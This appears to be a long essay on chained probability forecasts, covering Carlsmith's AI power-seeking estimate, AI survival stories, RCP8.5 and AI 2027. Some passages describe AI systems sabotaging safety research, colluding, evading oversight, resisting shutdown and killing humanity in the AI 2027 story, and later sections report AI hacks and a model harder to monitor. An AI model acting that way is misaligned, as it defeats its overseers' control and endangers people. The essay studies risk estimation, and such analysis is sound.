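The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in the philosopher Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He then gave each of six premises a probability of being true by 2070.

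| Premise | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
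| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. For example, he put the fourth premise at 65% because, if the earlier premises were true, people would probably be building dangerous systems that somebody would be tempted to use. The remaining 35% allowed for the possibility that smaller accidents had already taught people to be careful. Silver gave every step the same 50% without this kind of conditional thinking.

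In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. Small changes to several premises can produce an increase that large. If each of the first five probabilities rises by about 15% (from 40% to 46%, for instance), the result doubles.

He had warned that the figure was unstable. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He was also wary because the whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and because most of the people he discussed it with already shared his concern.

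Carlsmith addressed Yudkowsky's objections to multi-step arguments. He accepted that he might not have imagined the earlier premises being true vividly enough, and that adding premises might push the answer down. He also called his estimate a lower bound, because AI could seize power without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for cases like this. But he noted that using fewer premises can hide how much an argument depends on, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen.

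### What other people made of the same steps

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, found ten reviews of Carlsmith's report with their own probabilities. It also reported a new survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginal experts. Respondents gave a probability for each step and estimated the overall risk directly. The questions set no deadline and assumed that somebody had invented human-level AI, so the answers should be higher than Carlsmith's.

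| Respondents | Average answers for the steps, multiplied | Average direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| The 14 self-described experts | 29.6% | 39.1% |

Multiplying the steps gave a lower figure than the direct estimates in both groups, as Yudkowsky's argument implies it would. The survey can't show which figure is more accurate, and the direct estimates may have included routes to catastrophe that the steps left out. The author regarded the two methods as roughly in agreement. The groups differed most on how likely it was that AI that had already gained some power would go on to disempower nearly everyone. This estimate averaged 57% among all respondents and 76% among the experts, who may have become experts because they were worried.

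The essay gave a much lower headline estimate, 1.6%, and claimed that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. It argued that the unlikely steps in a long chain limit the overall risk. Suppose a disaster requires two steps, and each step is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. The four equally likely cases give risks of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, so the risk is below 10% in three of the four.

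This result is useful for planning research, because finding out which case is real would be very valuable. But a person who has to act before finding out should use the average chance of disaster across the four cases, which is 25% and can be high even when the typical case is fairly safe.

Nate Soares objects to the structure of Carlsmith's argument because he thinks catastrophe could come about in any of several ways. In an appendix, Carlsmith shows that reversing the wording does not settle this. He rewrote his six premises as six ways to be safe, starting with a 35% chance that the systems won't be feasible and a 20% chance that, if they are, there won't be strong incentives to build them. Because he kept the same probabilities, the chance of safety came to about 95%.

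Soares's objection is stronger against the individual premises. Carlsmith's fourth premise is true if *any* of the systems in use seek power and cause enough damage. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing such systems, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%, close to Carlsmith's 65%. A forecaster who pictured one careful company would have given this premise far too low a probability. Carlsmith had many developers in mind, and their varying levels of caution were one of his reasons for pessimism. So he and Soares disagree less about the form of the argument than about how many separate things must go right for humanity to be safe.

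### Estimating survival instead

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, started from the other end. They thought that when people hear a story of destruction, they naturally point out how speculative it is, and so never examine their own assumptions about how humanity would survive. They therefore asked what would have to happen for humanity to survive AI over the next few thousand years, and described four possibilities:

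- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to.

Any one of these safeguards is enough to prevent destruction, so Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction.

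| Forecaster | Technical plateau succeeds | Ban succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |
| Favours a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Favours alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

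Four safeguards that each fail 90% of the time therefore give a 66% chance of destruction, and four that each fail half the time give about 6%. A pessimist unsure of the figures might put each safeguard's chance of success anywhere from 5% to 25%, which gives a risk of between 32% and 81%. (The paper prints the lower figure as 24%, apparently by mistake.)

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5%, and that only an unreasonably confident optimist could put it far below that. In one of their examples, someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of success. To keep the total risk at 5% or less, they must also believe that alignment or oversight has at least a 75% chance of saving humanity if the plateaus fail.

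An optimist needs less confidence in each safeguard when all four contribute. A forecaster who gives each a 53% chance of working puts the chance that all four fail below 5%, and one who gives each 70% puts it at 0.8%. Both forecasters need far less confidence in any one safeguard than the strong optimist's 90%. The paper's conclusion therefore depends on its arguments that particular safeguards are weak, for example that a ban would need the agreement of countries racing to build the technology. Asking for survival stories helps reveal an optimist's assumptions, but it doesn't establish how likely each safeguard is to work.

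### Replies to the survival stories

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, pointed out that the result depends on how many safeguards there are and whether each can work without the others. He accepted the 50% figures for the sake of argument but noted that oversight might require using AI to control AI, which would work only if the controlling AI was aligned. If half of the possible oversight methods depend on alignment, they are lost once alignment fails, so the chance that oversight succeeds falls from 50% to 25% and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If another group of methods depends on a ban, so that only a third are left, the chance of destruction rises to 10.4%.

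Cappelen and colleagues define the chance of oversight as conditional on the failure of alignment, so in principle their formula already covers this. Grossi's concern is how people choose the number. A forecaster who knows nothing may put oversight at 50% without noticing that the earlier failure rules out the methods they have in mind. This is the first mistake Yudkowsky describes, and it again makes the danger look too small.

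Grossi also added a fifth safeguard, for survival stories that nobody has thought of. With a 50% chance of working, it halves the risk to about 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. He concluded that nobody has a sensible basis for estimating the chance of the unknown stories, or any total that depends on that estimate. Trying one safeguard can also weaken another. A failed ban might leave researchers less able to control a powerful AI when somebody eventually built one.

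Leonard Dung suggested estimating the risk from both survival stories and stories of destruction. He reasoned that a list of survival stories probably leaves out some ways to survive and so gives an upper bound on the risk, while a story of destruction such as Carlsmith's leaves out other ways to be destroyed and gives a lower bound. Dung also thought Cappelen and colleagues had neglected a survival story in which many powerful AI systems keep one another in check, even though some of them are completely beyond human control.

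In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted that their estimate was in principle an upper bound, but doubted that it was much too high. They compared it with estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. They thought it would be strange if the friend missed the party for a reason not on the list. The comparison favours their method, because we know from experience why friends miss parties but have no such experience of civilisations surviving superintelligent AI.

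Kate Vredenburgh questioned whether one successful safeguard is enough. Some dangers build up gradually, as banks became fragile before the financial crisis, and weaker AI used throughout the economy and the armed forces might do similar damage even if progress stopped. Cappelen and colleagues answered that AI able to cause extinction over hundreds of years would count as extremely powerful by their definition, so no technical plateau would have occurred. This definition keeps the formula correct but makes a plateau harder to achieve. A forecaster who gave a plateau a 50% chance while thinking only of sudden disasters would need to lower that estimate.

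### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying steps can make a disaster look unlikely or almost certain, depending on whether a forecaster lists the steps to disaster or the steps to survival. This can happen when the forecaster knows too little to give any step a probability other than 50%. If it takes four failures to destroy humanity, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the risk is about 6%. If humanity must instead pass four tests to survive, and has a 50% chance of passing each after passing the ones before it, the risk is about 94%.

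Harms gives an example with many more steps. To survive superintelligent AI for a century, humanity has to survive it every year. A forecaster who knows nothing about 2093 might consider a 99% chance of survival that year a cautious estimate, yet the same chance every year for 100 years gives a 63% chance of destruction. At 99.99% a year, the chance of destruction is 1%. Both annual figures look like near-certainty, and few people could say which fits a year so far away.

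In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues argue against oversight partly because they expect new abilities to advance faster than safety methods from time to time, and think such episodes would probably destroy humanity over a long enough period. A constant risk of 0.1% a year does add up to 63% over 1,000 years. But if people learned enough to halve the yearly risk every century, the total would be only about 18%. A civilisation that has controlled its machines for 500 years has presumably learned something about how to do it, so the estimated risk for later years should be lower.

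Another version of the error is to overestimate the probability of each of several separate routes to disaster. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total risk of about 40%, while ten with a 0.5% chance each give about 5%. As the experiments on splitting events showed, naming the parts of an event can make the whole seem more likely, so a long list of dangers tends to push the estimate up. The exaggeration is hardest to spot when someone says only that disaster could come by any of several routes, without giving a probability for any of them.

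### Testing a chain of estimates

One way to check a multiplied estimate without knowing the right answer is to suppose that a step fails and ask whether the disaster could still happen. If it could, the product covers only part of the danger, and the forecaster should add the probability of the other routes, as Carlsmith did with his extra percentage point or two. For a list of survival stories, a reader can ask whether one success would end the danger.

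A forecaster should be able to explain each conditional probability by describing the world in which the earlier steps have happened and what an observer would have learned from them. Assigning a probability of one half to each of six steps suggests that the forecaster did not do this.

Another way to check an estimate is to divide the argument into different steps. Carlsmith reduced his six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%, close to his original result. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent. A similar figure from somebody who had never seen the longer version would be more convincing.

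Dung's two bounds allow a further test. If the lower bound is higher than the upper, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This test works only if both bounds estimate the same probability. Carlsmith's 5% covers the period to 2070, while the survival stories cover thousands of years, so the moderate optimist's 6.25% neither confirms nor contradicts Carlsmith's figure.

Finally, a forecaster can estimate in advance how likely the outcome would be if the first few steps came true. In August 2015, Silver could have asked himself what chance he would give Trump after four successful stages. If he had said 70%, about what the betting market gave the following March, that figure would have replaced the two 50% estimates for the last two stages and raised his forecast from 1.6% to 4.4%. That is still very low for the eventual winner, so most of the error must have been in the first four stages.

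## Two written scenarios read as forecasts: high-emissions climate futures and AI 2027

Silver attached a probability to every stage of his forecast, which made it possible to find his mistake. Many scenarios describe a future in detail but include no estimate of how likely it is, and readers then supply their own, sometimes from little more than the title. Readers did this with RCP8.5, a greenhouse gas emissions pathway that researchers wrote for climate models, and again with AI 2027, a story about artificial intelligence that a small research group published in April 2025.

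### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

A climate model can't predict how much greenhouse gas people will emit, because that depends on population, incomes, technology and politics. For the IPCC's fifth assessment report, researchers therefore gave the models four preset scenarios, called Representative Concentration Pathways. The number in each name is the extra heating of the planet by 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP2.6 is the lowest and RCP8.5 the highest.

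In RCP8.5, the population grows quickly, incomes grow slowly and technology improves only modestly. Governments adopt no climate policies, and coal use increases about fivefold by the end of the century. Its developers described it in 2011 as "a scenario of comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions". It was at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios published by then. That doesn't give it a 10% chance of coming true, because modellers write scenarios to explore assumptions rather than sampling possible futures at random.

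To a modeller, "business as usual" can mean a future without new climate policy, used as a baseline for measuring what a policy would achieve. RCP8.5 fits that meaning fairly well. It was the only one of the four pathways without such policies, so it was the obvious choice for comparing action with inaction. In everyday English, though, "business as usual" means what happens if people carry on as they are.

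The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, a Canadian research centre, observed that scientific and popular writing had widely labelled RCP8.5 "business as usual", although its makers had developed it as a high-emissions scenario (PCIC, 2021). Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* called the pathway a worst case and, a paragraph later, a glimpse of a "business as usual" world. A reader could reasonably conclude that the worst case was also the expected one.

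### The dispute of 2020

In *Emissions*, a *Nature* comment, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that more realistic baselines lead to better policy. For example, if a study compares a world 2 °C warmer with one 5 °C warmer, climate policy appears to prevent 3 °C of warming. If the world would warm by only 3 °C without the policy, the policy prevents just 1 °C. Scientific American reported a further concern that an unreasonably bad scenario could make the goals of the Paris Agreement look less achievable than they are.

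Some climate scientists were unimpressed by the comment. Mann (2020) objected to it in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, noting that Hausfather had earlier argued for about 3 °C of warming under business as usual, while people citing IPCC projections typically gave 3 to 5 °C. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term, as the IPCC had already suggested, but didn't think that would change anything very substantive. He treated the dispute as one about wording, but the wording mattered a good deal for readers deciding what to expect by 2100.

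Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 more directly that August in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They compared the pathways with the total carbon dioxide that people had emitted since 2005, and RCP8.5 came within 1% of the real figure. According to their institute's announcement, Woodwell Climate's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, RCP8.5 was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies.

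The 1% match is accurate but weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways had hardly separated by 2020. RCP2.6, the lowest of the four, was the next closest, at about 7% too low. Suppose one world's emissions stay flat from 2005 and another's grow by 1% a year. After 15 years, the second world has emitted 7% more in total. By 2100 it has emitted 66% more, and its yearly emissions are over two and a half times as high.

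Critics replied in the same journal that, in a newer set of scenarios, two medium pathways matched recent emissions much better than the successor to RCP8.5 did. Schwalm and his co-authors answered that climate models left out feedbacks from living things and soils, and that RCP8.5 was still the best tool for assessing risk up to mid-century.

That last claim covers a shorter period than the phrase "business as usual" suggests. Even the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming* (2020) projects that human emissions between 2030 and 2050 would probably fall between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. Feedbacks such as thawing permafrost would then bring the outcome closer to RCP8.5. An engineer designing a drain to last until 2045 could therefore use RCP8.5 without believing that coal use will increase fivefold.

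### Lower emissions, and warming that could still pass 4 °C

Climate modellers run their experiments in coordinated rounds. For the next round, CMIP7, a team led by Van Vuuren (2026) designed new scenarios, published in April 2026. The highest emissions in the set are lower than in earlier sets. The lowest scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5 °C throughout the century, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from IAMC, a consortium of modellers.

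A forum summary, *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, attributes much of the change at the top of the emissions range to climate policy and cheap technology. At present prices for renewables and batteries, heavy use of coal for electricity is no longer plausible. According to the summary, the new set has no baseline scenario. Its scenarios assume less climate policy, current policy or more policy, and the current-policy scenario leads to about 2.9 °C of warming.

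*The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, questions whether the top of the range is low enough. It examined an early version of the high scenario, which assumed high population growth and slow progress in clean technology and reached about 3.5 °C by 2100. The critic objected that nobody had formally assessed whether this was plausible, so the choice of the "highest plausible" scenario rested on unknown factors. The objection to the word "plausible" is fair. A range for testing models does need an upper end, but its users should know whether anyone has estimated how likely that end is.

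Lower emissions don't guarantee mild warming. How warm the world gets also depends on how much carbon dioxide stays in the air and how strongly the temperature responds to it. IAMC warns that these uncertainties could still take warming above 4 °C by 2100 under the new high scenario. The law of total probability shows how much a lower pathway can contribute. The figures here are invented:

| Emissions pathway | Chance of the pathway | Chance of passing 4 °C on it | Contribution to the total |
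|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 60% | 3.0% |
| Medium | 70% | 8% | 5.6% |
| Low | 25% | 1% | 0.3% |

The total chance of passing 4 °C is about 9%, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the medium pathway. If the high pathway were impossible and its 5% probability were added to the medium pathway, the total would still be about 6%. Hausfather and Peters could therefore be entirely right about coal without having shown that the chance of severe warming is negligible.

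### What happens in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and co-author Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

In the story, the AI agents of 2025 are useful but unreliable. By early 2026 they have sped up OpenBrain's work on algorithms by 50%. Chinese spies steal a model called Agent-2 in February 2027. In March its successor outperforms the best human programmers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it to build better AI. By September, Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any human, but training has given it goals that OpenBrain did not intend.

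Researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and by December 2027 AI is far better than people at every cognitive task. It designs successors that share its goals. Robots build factories that build more robots, and the American and Chinese AIs, neither of which is loyal to humans, arrange a deal between the two countries. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design, has only a few months to test it, and gets lucky. Humans stay in control, but that control may rest with only a few people.

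The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they also tried to write an ending in which people had much longer to solve the problem, but couldn't make the international politics realistic. They included a second ending partly because a single one might have made them look more certain than they were.

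### A prediction, a median or a mode?

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a prediction. The introduction on its website calls the scenario "our best guess" and gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal. It also says that the story depicts one of many possible futures, and compares the forecasting task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. The printed version adds that "much of this is guesswork".

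The year in AI 2027's title was closer to a mode than a median. The mode is the single most likely year for an event, and the median is the date by which the forecaster thinks it has a 50% chance of having happened. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 5% chance of happening before 2027, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The mode is then 2027, but the median is 2030.

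In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The note seems to be a clarification rather than a retreat, since Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, already had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But a reader who saw only the title "AI 2027" would not have learned that 2027 was the modal year or that the medians were later.

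The table lists the forecasts Lifland gave in the interview, which he recorded some months before it was released in August 2026. He defines AGI as AI that is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

| Forecast | At publication, April 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland's median for AGI | about 2031 | 2035, perhaps soon 2034 |
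| Lifland's median for AI that automates coding | 2030 | 2032 |
| Most likely year for AGI, both authors | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |

Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median estimate of 2027 for AGI's arrival when the group began writing the scenario, but his estimate moved later as they worked. By the time the scenario appeared, he thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. When Lifland spoke, Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

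Lifland told AXRP's interviewer that the group behind AI 2027 had tried to get the main points right and then filled in specifics they knew were improbable. He recalled giving the particular goals they chose for the AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and by the conjunction rule the full story can be no more probable than that. In the ending that readers remember best, a hostile AI kills all humans. Even assuming that such an AI had taken over, Lifland put the chance of this below 50%, because keeping humans alive would take so few of its resources, and he said many of his co-authors had been close to 50%.

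Lifland also pointed out a problem with writing the most likely event at every step. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, "nothing extraordinary" is the best guess for every month, so a writer who always follows the best guess will produce a story without surprises. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 63%. A story built from best guesses can therefore be too calm as well as too dramatic, and Lifland thought the authors had probably included too few extraordinary events.

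Adding up best guesses about how long each stage will take causes a different error. In early 2026, Lifland's median dates were 2032 for automated coding and 2035 for AGI, but his median for the wait between them was 1.25 years. Adding that wait to the first date gives AGI in 2033, two years before his own median. The sum is too early because the wait for automated coding and the wait from there to AGI each have a small chance of being very long, and the total is long if either one is.

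### titotal's critique of the timeline model

*AI 2027* came with a statistical model meant to explain why AI might automate coding so soon. One part extends the trend in METR's measurements of the length of coding task that AI can complete. According to *AI 2027*, this "time horizon" doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

Much depends on whether the doublings themselves get faster. If the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before, the time horizon becomes infinite after:

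D + Dr + Dr² + ... = D / (1 − r)

With a first doubling of four months, r = 0.9 gives 40 months, r = 0.95 gives 80 months, and r = 0.99 gives 400 months, or 33 years. Past data can't easily distinguish these values, because the first few doublings look almost the same under all three. This simplified formula also leaves out how capable AI is today. If two systems started with the same doubling time, one limited to one-second tasks would reach tasks of unlimited length as soon as one that could already do hour-long tasks.

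Lifland gives two reasons to expect some acceleration. If AI eventually beats the best humans at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. He also thinks that a system able to do a 100-year task needs few new skills for a 500-year one. These arguments support an upward bend in the curve at some point, but they don't establish when. The original model gave 45% to steady doubling, 45% to accelerating doubling and 10% to a slowdown. In the later version, Lifland gave acceleration about 90%. He told AXRP that the method's two biggest limitations were the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and disagreement about what time horizon automated coding requires.

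In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, in which he or she questioned the reasons for the accelerating curve and asked whether the authors had been circulating a false graph. One section was titled "Six stories that fit the data", according to the outline from the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025). The central objection to single-path reasoning, put statistically, is that several futures can fit every measurement so far. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on models without strong conceptual justification or empirical validation.

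The authors conceded some points. They paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes, and in July 2025 they announced updates that pushed the model's median back by a year and a half. In December they replaced an incorrectly generated curve on the website. But *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the remaining problems made the model bad. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought much of the disagreement was about how closely a model's curves should match past data. He welcomed the scrutiny but considered titotal too strict in several places.

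The scenario's year came mainly from Kokotajlo's earlier judgement rather than from the model. Lifland explained that the group did the timeline work late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes. An error in the model therefore didn't refute the date, but the model wasn't independent evidence for it either.

### Checking the predictions for 2025

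The authors graded their own scenario in February 2026. For each measurable prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the story, and they arrived at the overall figure of about 65%. The average hides large differences:

- Revenue: OpenAI's annual rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- Coding test: they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
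- Valuation: their leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that in October.
- Competition: they had imagined rivals three to nine months behind the leader, and judged the real gap to be two months at most.

Some results depended on the comparison used. METR's measurements were rising at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reached the scenario's date, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph, so progress looked either on schedule or about a third too slow, depending on which curve a reader had seen. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, gives 75%, but the authors trusted that figure less because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

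Another shortfall arose because the authors overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. They made that estimate before METR published a trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project later estimated that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year.

If everything continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved these dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. One of the authors later told the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading, and that valuation was about on track.

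The authors assigned these grades themselves, but they published the individual predictions and results so that others could check them. The grades also cover the easier part of the scenario, because its forecasts up to 2026 mostly extended existing trends. The authors warned that their uncertainty increased substantially after that. In October 2026, the theft of Agent-2 and everything that follows from it were still in the future.

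### The case for writing one concrete scenario

The authors knew that a vaguer story would be more likely to come true. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that many people had discussed the possibility of an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. A specific story lets critics point to the step where it goes wrong and helps people who accept it decide what to work on.

Writing AI 2027 in detail also helped its authors see how little room to act they thought governments would have, because they failed to write a convincing slow and safe ending. They began at the present day and repeatedly asked what would happen next, which is close to following a single path. But they discarded the result and started again several times, explored many other branches, and ran about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played out the events.

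Their other main argument is that specific predictions make forecasters accountable. Everyone could see that the prediction of 85% on a coding test was wrong, but nobody can grade the claim that AI "could be transformative". Kokotajlo had also published a scenario in 2021. *AI 2027* acknowledges that it got many things wrong, but credits it with predicting, more than a year before ChatGPT, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. That is a good reason to read his next scenario, though one earlier success is a very small reference class.

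Another advantage, in Lifland's view, is that a scenario feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument. This helps an author reach people, but it can also make the outcome seem more probable without any new evidence, as the experiments on imagined and explained outcomes found. The best protection would have been rival scenarios in equal detail. The authors invited them and offered thousands of dollars in prizes, but Lifland was disappointed that few were as good as he had hoped.

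### What the labels did to readers

People attached the label "business as usual" to a high-emissions climate pathway whose makers had given it no probability. AI 2027 was named by its own authors, and Lifland accepts that the title contributed to readers' focus on the timing. Some readers fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct common misunderstandings about its forecasts. The subtitle "most likely year, though probably later" would have prevented some of them.

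Defenders of both scenarios could point to their early accuracy, but it supports them less than it seems to. RCP8.5 matched emissions to 2020 partly because very different pathways had barely diverged by then. AI 2027 has two endings, which share the same events until October 2027. Even if all those events came true, that would not be evidence for extinction over survival. It would show that the authors understood the early steps, which might be a reason to trust them more about the later ones.

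A failed scenario can also mislead people into dismissing the wider risk. The decline of coal has made the emissions in RCP8.5 much less likely, but it has not removed the chance of 4 °C of warming. If 2028 begins without superhuman AI, the date in AI 2027 will have been wrong. The authors' median estimates were already later, so this would be only modest evidence against their broader view, and little evidence about dangers that don't depend on such rapid progress.

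The new climate scenarios include no baseline, or default future, and names such as "high" and "medium" describe only the level of emissions. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had released another work with a year in its title, *AI 2040*. Lifland told AXRP that the group's next scenario, then in preparation, was partly prescriptive and had the American government acting as the authors hope it would. Anyone who reads such a scenario as a forecast will mistake its recommendations for predictions.

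## The dispute over whether AI is likely to cause human extinction

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleague Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher, agreed and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hubinger's estimate made headlines with hardly any account of how extinction would happen, whereas *AI 2027* had told a detailed story without saying how probable it was.

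These statements differ more than they seem to. Coxon said "could" without giving a probability, and his deadline was about four years away. Hubinger gave a probability over ten years. If the risk stayed constant, 10% over ten years would be about 4% over four. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% expects humanity to survive, although ">10%" has no upper limit.

Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low, so someone who replies that today's chatbots are harmless is not disagreeing with him. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as worrying about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arising from "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making such a system safe.

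### Five links in a chain

Sceptics objected that people were treating a possible outcome as a likely one. In one version of the argument, extinction requires five things: AI becomes far more capable, it gains power in the real world, technical safeguards fail, institutions such as companies and governments fail, and people fail to intervene. On this view, none of these has happened yet, and preventing any one of them would prevent extinction.

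The charge fits Coxon's "could" better than Hubinger's ">10%", because Hubinger stated a probability. However, his post did not include the reasoning needed to check it. If the five links were the only path to extinction, a 10% risk would require each link to have an average probability of about 63%, given the ones before it. At 50% each the risk would be about 3%, and at 80% each it would be about 33%. Counting the links therefore doesn't show whether Hubinger is right.

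There is more evidence about capability than about the other links. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to take this link seriously. But higher test scores don't show whether or when an AI could deceive its supervisors for months.

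An AI would have to be very capable to take over by itself, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that it only has to surpass enough human abilities, not all of them, to become very dangerous. It might need less capability if people used it as a weapon, which Axios describes as a separate path to catastrophe. Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, report the fear that AI could help unskilled but malicious people create viruses. The attacker would supply the motive and some of the practical work.

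Power in the real world is harder to acquire than knowledge. In ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, Mark Molyneux, a technology executive, points out that an AI can't launch a nuclear weapon just by deciding to, because physical barriers separate an instruction from its execution. Another executive, Dom Selvon, warns in the same article that companies are giving software agents real credentials and authority. Such access falls far short of control over an arsenal. Some physical power is necessary for extinction, but an AI could obtain it through people it had persuaded or deceived. This link also depends on capability, because people will probably trust a more useful system with more tasks.

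An AI with the goal of harming people would have to get past any safeguards, unless its developer had installed none. Safeguards have already failed on a small scale. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged that their AI systems had carried out hacks. ITPro reports that OpenAI dropped plans for its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model had become harder to monitor. This is evidence that a safeguard was weakening, but also that a company responded to the warning.

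The evidence about institutions is mixed. CBS News reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but that Anthropic did not share its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with any security body outside the United States. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI research. Institutional failure is a necessary link only if institutions could otherwise have stopped the disaster in time. Institutions can also fail by doing nothing, so observers may be unable to identify a moment when this link happened.

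Broad and Metz write that companies today can simply shut off AI systems that go rogue, although some experts fear that later systems will resist. Extinction by any slow process requires this protection to fail. But people can intervene only if they notice the danger, and an AI that could hide from automatic monitoring might also be able to hide from people.

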